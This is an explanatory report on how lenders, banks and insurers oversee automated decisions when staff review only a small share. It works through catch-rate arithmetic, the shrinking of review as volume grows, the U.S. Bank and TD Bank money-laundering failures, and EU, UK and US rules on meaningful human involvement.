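# Human review of automated financial decisions when only a small share is checked

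## Automated financial decisions and the people who check them

Banks, lenders, payment firms and insurers make a very large number of small decisions about individual customers, such as whether to grant a loan, allow a card payment, look into a transfer or pay a claim. Software now makes many of them alone. An *automated decision* is a decision on a loan, payment, alert or claim that takes effect without a person judging the case. The software may be a statistical model that learned from past cases or a list of fixed rules. Firms automate because a program is fast, cheap and consistent, and because few of them could hire enough people to read every file. They usually keep some people in the process, both to handle cases that software handles badly and to check whether it is deciding well. These people see only a small share of cases. Whether they still control the system depends on which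 cases they see, how carefully they look, and what they can do about the mistakes they find.

### One loan application

When someone applies for a personal loan, the lender first gathers data on their income, existing debts, credit history and past repayment. Some of it comes from the applicant and some from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records on borrowers and supplies lenders with scores. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), by researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) who interviewed people working in lending, describes the next steps at German banks. The bureau's score goes into the bank's own model, which calculates the risk of default and converts it into a traffic-light rating. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reads the financial data and makes the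 final decision.

Two cut-offs separate the three colours. In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 100, and the lender approves every application at 70 or above and refuses every one below 40. The system hands only the applications in between to a person before the decision takes effect, and each such handover is called a *referral*. The lender chooses both cut-offs and can move them. If it lowers the approval cut-off to 60 and raises the refusal cut-off to 50, the band between them shrinks from 30 points to 10, and analysts have fewer applications to review.

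In HIIG's account, front-desk staff can see the credit scores but have no authority to decide a case when the light is green or red. They can sometimes get around this with a colleague's help. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker told the adviser to process the application manually. This workaround depends on the customer talking to an employee who knows whom to ask, so it may not be available at a lender that works only online.

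Some weeks later, a quality team may review a sample of finished decisions and judge whether each outcome was right. For green and red cases, this is often the first time anyone at the lender looks at the file. Referral sends people only the cases near the cut-offs, where the model rates the risk as middling, so it does not catch cases where the model is confident but wrong. If a data error doubles an applicant's income, the application may score 85 and be approved automatically, and no analyst will see it unless the later sample includes it.

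HIIG's researchers also found that most widely used procedures are rigid if-then rules, that adaptive AI is still uncommon in judging creditworthiness, and that some bank employees do not know which of the two their bank uses. The adoption figures below are harder to interpret because automated lending decisions do not necessarily use AI.

### Fraud blocks, laundering alerts, claims and agents

Card-fraud software has a fraction of a second to approve or block a payment because the customer is waiting at the till, so no employee can review the case before the decision takes effect. A wrong block is easy to undo, since the cardholder notices at once and can usually confirm the payment and try again. A fraudulent payment that the software approves may go unnoticed until the cardholder reads the statement, and the cardholder then has to dispute the charge to recover the money.

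Money-laundering controls run much more slowly. Monitoring software flags unusual transfers, and the alerts wait in a queue, often for days, until an analyst closes them or passes them on for a possible report to the authorities. The automated decision here is to close an alert without sending it to an analyst. A bank can reopen a closed alert if it has a reason to, but customers will not complain that the software wrongly closed one, because they generally do not learn that the alert existed.

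Insurance claims fall between these two in speed. Software can pay a small, simple claim in minutes, while a claims handler takes weeks to review a large or suspicious one. An insurer can correct a wrongful refusal if the claimant objects, but many claimants do not. Money paid on a bad claim is hard to get back.

Payments by AI agents, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks on its own, are as fast as card payments but harder to reverse, since a completed transfer to a stranger's account may be impossible to recover. Who reviews a payment depends on limits that the firm sets beforehand. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by the body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, a ban on direct access to payment systems,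 and an audit trail of what the agent did. Without that ban, an agent can make a payment below the value limit before anyone has checked it.

### Forms of oversight

The *review fraction* is the share of all decisions that a person looks at, before or after they take effect. Review beforehand can stop a wrong payment but makes the customer wait. Review afterwards delays nobody, but the reviewer can only try to repair the outcome, and for some decisions little can be repaired. An *override* is a reviewer's change to the system's decision at either stage.

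People use "human in the loop" loosely for all of this. The Financial Stability Board uses it only for human approval of every decision the AI makes, and suggests that this may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. It uses "human on the loop" for a person who intervenes periodically or only where necessary, for example when the system's confidence is low. By these definitions, the lender with the traffic light has people on the loop, because an analyst decides each yellow case but the green and red ones take effect without review. HIIG's title uses "human in the loop" for the same arrangement, and a bank's annual report might too. A reader can learn more from the share of decisions a person approves before they take effect than from the label. If that share is less than 100%, the arrangement is on the loop in the Board's sense.

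The Board names four further forms, and a firm can combine them. With a "human in command", managers decide how much autonomy the system gets and set its limits. A "kill switch" lets a person halt the system or hand its work back to staff. "Contestability" lets customers appeal decisions, such as a refused application. With "AI in the loop", software monitors the system and alerts people, who respond. Of the six forms, only human in the loop guarantees that a person looks at every decision.

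The consultation is not binding, and its terminology may not last. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry members of a UK forum on AI in finance already doubted that people could stay in the loop as AI agents spread, and thought that doing so might become "increasingly strained".

### How much is automated

Official figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. Neither authority has a product to sell, but participation was voluntary, as Whittaker noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to respond. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026),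 196 firms responded and 86% of them use AI, compared with 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between editions.

The detailed questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% have deployed agents of some kind, mostly to support decisions that people make. Agents can act within preset rules at 46% of the firms and need a person's approval for certain actions at 22%, while only 2%, or about two firms, have agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% use agents, or plan to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. DIGIT also reports that 94% have firm-wide AI policies, but only around half report ongoing monitoring of their systems.

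The 2% is a share of firms and does not measure how many decisions each firm automates. It also covers only agents, a recent kind of software, and leaves out the scoring models and if-then rules that have approved and refused loans for years. It therefore does not show that people still make nearly all the decisions. The regulators' 2024 survey came closer to measuring automated decisions. According to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), 55% of AI use cases in that survey involved some automated decision-making, but a use case may cover ten decisions a month or a million.

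Upstart (2026), a US lending marketplace that works with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 were fully automated, down from 92% a year before. Upstart counts a loan as fully automated if it went from the first rate request to final funding without Upstart requiring any human involvement. For car loans and home equity lines, the process only has to be automated up to approval, because local rules can require a person to act before funding. The figure excludes Cash Line, a revolving credit product.

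The 91% is a share of the 558,014 loans originated in the quarter, so people at Upstart had some part in roughly 50,000 loans, though they may have done no more than check a document. The figure leaves out applications that did not end in a loan. Upstart says 19.7% of rate inquiries end in a loan, which implies about 2.8 million inquiries. Some of the people who did not get a loan will have turned down an offer and others will have been refused, but the 91% does not show how many of those refusals a person looked at. Upstart also has reason to want the figure to be high, because it sells automation to its partner banks.

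The bank survey of autumn 2026 also comes from interested parties. The research firm FT Longitude produced it with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks, by surveying 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports that 299 of the 300 banks use AI somewhere in credit and risk decisions, 76% expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, and 42% have no defined kill switch for models that cross preset limits. Vendors benefit from the impression that everyone is automating and that controls lag behind, so the forecast deserves some skepticism. The near-universal use of AI is easier to believe, because "use" includes models that only give an analyst a score. The Financial Stability Board finds that banks remain more cautious about AI in core customer-facing decisions than in operations and risk management.

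### Three ways to lose control

Oversight of automated financial decisions can weaken because people see fewer cases, check them less carefully, or lose the power to change the outcome.

The share of decisions that people review can fall without anyone deciding to cut back. If a team reviews 2,000 files a month while the firm grows from 20,000 decisions a month to 100,000, the share falls from 10% to 2%. Moving the cut-offs for review has a similar effect. The firm can at least measure this drop from its own logs.

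It is harder to tell when reviewers have become less careful, because a hurried approval and a considered one leave the same entry in the file. Reviewers can become less careful because of time pressure or *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself.

Reviewers may be unable to change an outcome for technical reasons, such as when a transfer has already settled, or for organisational ones. HIIG's front-desk staff, for example, can see the score on the screen but have no authority over it. Similarly, a quality team's findings may go into a monthly report that no manager has to act on.

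The Financial Stability Board calls oversight meaningful, as opposed to nominal, when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". For design purposes, *nominal oversight* here means review that exists on paper but rarely changes a decision or the system. Oversight can be nominal even when a large share of decisions is reviewed. For example, a bank may require a person to approve every loan but allow only ten seconds for each. Another bank may employ excellent analysts but have them study last month's payments, which can no longer be reversed.

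### A lender with 100,000 decisions a month

A hypothetical lender's software makes 100,000 decisions on loan applications each month, excluding applications referred to analysts. Of these decisions, 1,000 (1%) are wrong. Staff review 2,000 (2%) of the 100,000 after they have taken effect. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

In the example, a decision is wrong if a competent person with the complete file and enough time would have decided otherwise under the lender's own policy. This definition covers both creditworthy applicants whom the software refused and approvals based on a false income. A default does not by itself make the approval wrong, because a lender that approves applicants with a 5% risk of default expects one in twenty of them to default.

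The lender reviews so few files because review takes staff time. If a proper review takes fifteen minutes and an employee works 150 hours a month, the lender needs three to four employees to review the 2,000 files. Reviewing all 100,000 would require about 167 employees, and the lender would lose most of what it saved by automating.

Only the reader knows the 1% figure. The lender's managers have to rely on complaints, defaults that show up months later, and whatever the reviewers write down about 2,000 files.

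## What a small review can and cannot catch

Review corrects a wrong decision only if someone opens the file, recognises the mistake and then changes the outcome. The *catch rate*, the share of all the system's wrong decisions that review corrects, is the product of these steps:

catch rate = share of errors that reach a reviewer × detection rate × share of recognised errors that staff correct

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. It is below 100% in practice, partly because people come to trust software that is usually right. For the lender with 100,000 decisions a month, we assume it is 60%.

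Suppose the lender picks its 2,000 files at random. They are 2% of the decisions, so on average they contain 2% of the 1,000 errors, or 20. If reviewers recognise 12 of the 20 and staff correct all 12, the catch rate is 2% × 60% × 100% = 1.2%. Training reviewers to recognise every error would raise the rate only to 2%, because the other 980 errors are in files that nobody opened. The rate could easily be lower. If a third of the recognised errors cannot be corrected, say because the money has already gone, staff correct 8 and the catch rate is 0.8%.

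*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on US food-assistance payments. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. Even if reviewers check every flag, they correct only 64% of the visible errors.

The catch rate doesn't count errors that reviewers introduce. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, changes an output that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. If the lender's reviewers wrongly change 1% of the 1,980 sound decisions in the random sample, they create about 20 errors while correcting 12.

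### Reviewing the decisions the system is least sure of

A lender can improve on this by no longer choosing files at random. Many models attach a confidence score to each decision, so the lender can send reviewers the 2,000 files with the lowest scores. Suppose these contain 150 errors. Reviewers now catch 90 of them, or 9% of all errors, in the same staff time. They miss the other 60, and the remaining 850 errors are in files that no one reviews.

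The assumption of 150 errors in the reviewed files looks generous, because it makes errors 7.5 times as common there as in the whole. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) gives comparable figures for software that labels the sentiment of a text towards a named entity. In one collection of texts, 42.22% of the least-confident tenth of predictions were wrong, against 13.18% overall. In another, the figures were 33.59% and 7.60%. Errors were therefore three to four times as common in the low-confidence tenth, which held about 32% of all errors in the first collection and 44% in the second. A reviewer who caught every error in that tenth would still have missed more than half of the total. A narrower slice can have a higher error rate, so 7.5 times is possible. At 4.4 times, the lender's 2,000 reviewed files would hold 88 errors, and reviewers would catch 53.

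Another reason to think it generous is that referral has already removed the borderline applications. The software scored the remaining cases with fairly high confidence, and among these the scores may separate right from wrong decisions less well. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that two small language models gave with at least 95% confidence. Only about three-quarters were correct, and discarding the least certain fifth raised accuracy by just 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Credit models are a different kind of software, so these figures do not apply to them, but a lender that reviews only after referral faces the same difficulty.

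### Why some errors come with high confidence

A confidence score describes how clearly the inputs point to one outcome, given what the model learned from past cases. It does not measure whether the inputs are true. An income doubled by a data error raises the score just as a true income of that size would. A reviewer will also miss some false inputs. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI cannot flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed, since the documents contain no sign of it. Twenty-seven jurisdictions start at or above the 6% error rate at which states must share benefit costs. Under this assumption, checking AI flags alone brings 19 of them below 6% in the simulation. If AI can also detect undisclosed information, all 27 fall below it.

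The mix of applicants can also change, and a lender that sets its review cut-off using last year's applicants is relying on this year's being similar. If the lender starts to advertise to self-employed people, a score that was reliable for salaried applicants may not be reliable for them, and the lender cannot tell this from the score. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model's answers with at least 90% confidence were wrong 3.9% of the time on one set of biology questions and 38.1% of the time on another. The higher figure is based on only 21 answers, with a confidence interval from 21% to 59%, but even the bottom of that interval is five times the error rate on the easier set.

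Errors can also come from rules. Suppose a rule in the lender's software excludes parental allowance from income, contrary to the lender's policy, so the software wrongly refuses 400 parents a month. Each scores around 20, far below the refusal cut-off of 40. None of these cases is borderline, so a review of uncertain decisions will miss nearly all of them every month until the rule is changed.

### How the reviewed share shrinks

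The lender's catch rate of 9% is unlikely to last. Suppose the lender reviews every decision with a confidence score below a cut-off, and then goes through two rounds of growth.

In the first round, volume rises to 150,000 decisions a month, of which 1,500 are wrong. The old cut-off would now send 3,000 files to a team that can read 2,000, so a manager lowers it to match the team's capacity. The manager also notices that reviewers leave 95.5% of the decisions they read unchanged, which looks like wasted effort. The manager therefore lowers the cut-off again, to send 1,500 files, and moves a reviewer to other work. In the second round, volume reaches 200,000, the team stays at its new size, and the manager cuts the queue to 1,000 files for the same reason.

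| | Start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Files reviewed | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Review fraction | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 68 | 45 |
| Catch rate | 9% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 910 | 1,432 | 1,955 |

The table assumes that 7.5% of reviewed decisions are wrong, whatever share is reviewed. A smaller share would probably contain more errors per file, so the number of errors caught might fall less sharply than the table shows. But nobody in the example proposed catching fewer errors, and the monthly report would not show the drop, because in every column reviewers change 4.5% of the files they read.

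The manager's inference is unsound for two reasons. First, reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the files they read, so the automated decisions look more accurate than they are. If reviewers became more careless and caught only 30% of errors, they would change only about 2% of files, and the case for cutting review would look even stronger. Second, the files they read provide no evidence about the files now exempt from review, which may include the parents and the false incomes.

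Two banks have gone through much the same process as the lender in the table. According to the US Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), U.S. Bank capped the number of money-laundering alerts based on its staffing and hid this from its regulator. In 2009 its own anti-money-laundering officer had described those staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* on TD Bank, which the bank accepted in a plea agreement, describes a "flat cost paradigm" under which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26% and alerts piled up. Between 2014 and late 2022 it added no new monitoring scenarios (the rules that generate alerts) and removed at least nine. From January 2018 to April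 2024, its automated monitoring left out 92% of transactions by volume, some of them low-risk. Prosecutors treated both banks' failures as wilful, but the lender gets into trouble with only a fixed headcount and a plausible argument about efficiency.

One remedy is to let volume grow only as fast as review capacity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the work exceeds it, the firm must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper is about AI agents, but the rule suits a lender equally well. At 150,000 decisions a month, keeping the review fraction at 2% means checking 3,000 files, which takes five reviewers instead of three or four.

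Cutting review is sometimes reasonable. MedPAC advises the US Congress on Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its chapter *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) describes a trial for home health agencies in several states. Medicare's contractors first review all of an agency's claims. After six months, an agency that has complied with the rules can move to spot checks on 5% of its claims. The evidence for reducing review comes from all of the agency's claims, including the kind that reviewers will no longer see, whereas the lender's manager had evidence only from the files that the model had picked.

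### Correcting cases and controlling the system

So far, this report has measured review by how many individual mistakes it corrects. A small review will always do badly by that measure because reviewers can correct mistakes only in the files they check. If they detect 60% of the errors in those files, correcting half of the lender's errors through random review would require reading 83% of all files, which would take about 139 people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems that needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same reliability target of only 76%.

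Review can also show how well the system is working, so that the firm can change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people in this role, who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This kind of review doesn't require many files, but the sample has to represent all decisions, and the reviewers need the power to act on what it shows.

Medicare needs to review very few claims to estimate its error rate. Its contractors process more than 1.1 billion claims a year, mostly by automated checks, and Medicare reviews a random sample of about 37,500, or roughly one in 29,000. According to MedPAC, that sample yields an estimate that 6.6% of payments in 2025 were improper, worth $28.8 billion. It also shows where errors are most common, with a rate of 24.2% for suppliers of medical equipment and 3.2% for inpatient hospital care. Missing or insufficient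 documents account for 68% of the improper payments, so the figure doesn't measure fraud, or even how much care was unjustified. Correcting errors in the sampled claims would hardly justify the review on its own.

If an agency uses a small sample only to correct the cases in it, it may identify little of the total money paid in error. This happened in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. A random sample of 930 people produced an estimate of $23.7 billion in improper payments for 2023. Separate audits for the years 2011 to 2015 counted overpayments only for the people sampled, and identified between $3.3 million and $13.5 million a year. The years differ and the audits covered only some insurers' contracts, but most of the gap exists because the audits did not extrapolate beyond their samples. For 2018 onwards, Medicare adopted rules that let it apply a sample's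 error rate to a larger group of enrollees in the same contract, so it can now use a small sample to claim much larger repayments.

In the lender's case, a random sample of 2,000 files will include about 8 of the 400 parents, and reviewers will recognise perhaps 5 of those errors. Correcting only those 5 achieves very little. But if someone asks why five parents on leave were all refused, finds the rule, repairs it and reruns the month's refusals, the lender corrects 400 errors and prevents the next 400. The targeted sample would have caught more errors that month, but the rule would have stayed in place. Managers would also have seen 90 mistakes in 2,000 files and estimated an error rate of 4.5%, when the true rate is 1%. The random sample's 12 mistakes give an estimate of 0.6%, which is too low because reviewers miss some errors, but the lender can adjust it once it knows the detection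 rate.

Small random samples are good at exposing common faults, although the number of errors they find will vary by chance from month to month. But a fault that causes 20 errors a month puts fewer than one in the sample on average, so it could continue for a long time before anyone noticed a pattern.

A small review is also useless if nobody acts on what it finds. U.S. Bank regularly investigated a limited number of transactions just outside its alert limits to see whether the limits were wrong. The Department of Justice says the bank learned from these tests that it should have reported more than 25%, and at times as much as 80%, of the transactions tested. Employees asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests. When it later reanalysed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 further alerts and filed 2,121 reports of suspicious activity. TD Bank's executives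 knew of this case, and one told an oversight committee that TD did test below its thresholds. According to the Department of Justice, however, TD had effectively stopped by early 2018 and tested only one of about 40 monitoring scenarios over the next five years.

### Is it enough to review the costliest cases?

A manager might reply that some errors matter more than others. If people check the largest loans and payments, the errors they never see are small, so they may catch a small share of errors by number but a reasonable share by value.

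Under Lonkar's rule, review pays if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the probability that a decision is right, *r* is the probability that it is still wrong after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. At $40 an hour, a fifteen-minute review costs $10. If a decision has a 1% chance of being wrong and review catches 60% of errors, *q* is 0.99 and *r* is 0.004, so review pays when an error would cost more than about $1,667. The lender should therefore review its large loans.

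Suppose an error on one of the 2,000 largest loans costs $20,000, an error on any other decision costs $1,000, and 1% of each group is wrong. The large loans then contain 20 errors worth $400,000, and the rest contain 980 errors worth $980,000. Reviewing the large loans costs $20,000 in staff time and prevents $240,000 of losses, which is an excellent return but only 17% of the total losses. If an error on a large loan cost $200,000, review would prevent 48%, so the case for reviewing the largest transactions is much stronger for a business in which a few transactions account for most of the money.

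The remaining $980,000 loss comes from errors that each cost less than $1,667, so by Lonkar's rule none of those decisions is worth reviewing individually. The lender can reduce this loss only by finding causes that many small errors share, and a sample of large loans is poorly suited to finding them.

The ranking also depends on whose losses the lender counts. When the lender wrongly refuses a parent, it loses some interest, perhaps a few hundred dollars, and the parent may lose a home. If the lender ranks cases by its own exposure, all 400 refusals go to the bottom of the list.

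## What law and supervisors count as real human involvement

If the software wrongly refuses a parent, that parent has legal rights no matter where the lender ranks the case. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, those rights depend partly on whether a person was really involved in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as real involvement. Bank supervisors focus more on whether the firm as a whole controls its software, and only part of their guidance concerns the individual reviewer.

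### European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender can automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In an older post on auditing AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, wrote that these safeguards "cannot be token gestures".

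Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a firm cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee press a button at the end of the process. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

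In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit bureaus as well (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the bank would be unable to give one and the law would not require the bureau to do so.

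Under the ruling, an analyst's name on the file is not enough for the lender with the traffic light to show real human involvement. If analysts nearly always follow the bureau's score, the bureau has made an automated decision before the file reaches them. That conclusion is much harder to support if the score is one input among many and analysts often depart from it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the lender using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither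 article requires anyone to approve every loan decision. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification.

Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so lenders should check the current consolidated text for the date.

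The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, is more useful to a refused borrower than Article 22. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If the lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions made with human involvement, so an applicant refused by an analyst in the yellow band can use it.

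### United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A lender can generally make such decisions without any of the EU's three justifications if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

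Two restrictions remain. A firm that uses sensitive data, such as health records, to make a significant decision by software alone needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal ground. This affects an insurer whose software settles health claims. A firm also cannot make a significant decision by software alone if it relies on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis that covers pre-approved purposes such as preventing crime. A bank that automatically freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud therefore needs another legal basis.

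Parliament left "meaningful" undefined, apart from an instruction to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The detail comes from the regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), gives five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
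- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the firm should record what the reviewer did. People who design the system do not count as involved, because they finish their work long before any particular applicant appears. Employees who only enter the data do not count either.

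The same Act contains a much weaker test, but it applies only to the intelligence services, so lenders cannot use it. Under that test, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". HIIG's front-desk staff might provide such an opportunity, since they can sometimes ask a colleague to process a red case manually, but for most applicants nobody uses it.

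The ICO's criteria could still change. It consulted on the draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later that year. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

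### United States

American banking supervisors have no equivalent test for individual cases. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other banking agencies, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The ICO wants similar qualities in a reviewer. But the American experts examine the model, so a bank could satisfy the guidance without anyone reviewing an individual application.

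The guidance is also narrow. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. Davis Polk's *Visual memo* reports that the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned on 9 July. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

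The guidance also excludes simple fixed rules, because it defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory. The rule that wrongly excludes parental allowance is probably not a model in this sense, though someone validating the scoring model's inputs might find it. The EU's AI Act also excludes software that only executes rules people wrote. In Britain, the ICO's draft says that a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple human rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. That exception is unlikely to help the lender, because its rule feeds into a score that evaluates the applicant's finances, and the ICO treats an evaluation of personal information as a decision.

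California comes closer to the European approach. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including lending, must follow privacy rules that define human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. But the state's privacy statute exempts personal information already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what a bank collects from loan applicants, so the definition is mainly useful to lenders as a short checklist.

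### The lender's three routes

The lender's software refers some applications to an analyst, who decides them. It decides another 100,000 each month on its own. The quality team reads 2,000 of these afterwards, and nobody looks at the other 98,000.

| | Analyst decides first | Reviewer samples it afterwards | Nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Not solely automated if the analyst has real influence, but the bureau's score may be | Solely automated | Solely automated |
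| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Borrower can request a review | Borrower can request a review | Borrower can request a review |
| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft criteria | Not solely automated if the analyst meets the criteria | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| California, where its rules apply | Human involvement if the analyst meets all three conditions | Probably none | None |
| US model-risk guidance | No test for single cases | No test for single cases, but useful evidence about the model | No test for single cases |

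An analyst who handles referred loans is meaningfully involved if they read the accounts, can approve loans despite their scores and sometimes do so. Referral alone is not enough. The analyst in the earlier example, who gets ten seconds per loan, is not meaningfully involved, even though that bank reviews 100% of its loans and this lender reviews 2%.

In Britain, if a lender makes 100,000 automated decisions and has people review 2% of them after they take effect, all 100,000 still count as solely automated. The review comes too late to change the status of the 2%, and the ICO's draft says that ad hoc spot-checks are insufficient because some decisions will go unchecked. The lender therefore owes the safeguards to every applicant for whom the decision is significant. If reviewers instead studied the 2,000 sampled files before the applicants got an answer, those 2,000 could qualify as human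 decisions, but the other 98,000 would still be solely automated.

Offering the safeguards only to people it refused would be risky for the lender. The parallel British rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), cover only decisions with an adverse effect, but the general rules contain no such limit. An approval commits the borrower to a debt, which is a legal effect. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* also reports the ICO's advice that, when decisions affect some people more than others, a firm should protect everyone unless it can accurately separate the two groups.

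Spot-checks also cannot serve as the human intervention that applicants are entitled to, because the firm starts them rather than the applicant. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human *involvement*, which happens while the decision is being made, from human *intervention*, which the affected person requests afterwards. The person who handles a request must have access to the original data, consider any new evidence from the applicant and be able to change the result. The firm has one month to act, which it can extend by two more for complex or repeated requests.

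The lender therefore needs a separate queue for review requests and should budget for it. Suppose 40,000 of its 100,000 monthly decisions are refusals and 1% of the people refused ask for a review. If each of those 400 requests takes half an hour, because the reviewer has new evidence to read, the lender needs 200 hours of review a month. That is work for between one and two employees, in addition to the three or four who read the sample.

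Reviewing a sample still has a legal use, because it can supply the evidence supervisors want that the model works. But no British rule on automated decisions requires the lender to review a particular fraction of its files, and a lender could meet the four safeguards while knowing very little about how often its software is wrong. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, describes a choice for employers between consistent human involvement and full automation with safeguards. A system that uses people only for occasional checks falls under full automation.

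### Approving each decision or answering for the whole process

Supervisors and data-protection lawyers disagree about how much a person's approval of a single output should count. At this lender, properly approving all 100,000 decisions would take about 167 employees. If ten employees had to approve them all, each would have less than a minute per file. One view is that the firm would do better to make someone responsible for the whole process, with the power to set its limits, inspect its results and stop it.

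In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board accepted that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or performed by AI, while firms and individuals keep ultimate accountability. The draft's tenth sound practice, on human oversight, ties the form of oversight to the risk, autonomy and complexity of each use. It also suggests that firms define triggers for switching between forms, so that a system with worsening results would get closer human attention. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, welcomed the consultation in its reply of 21 July.

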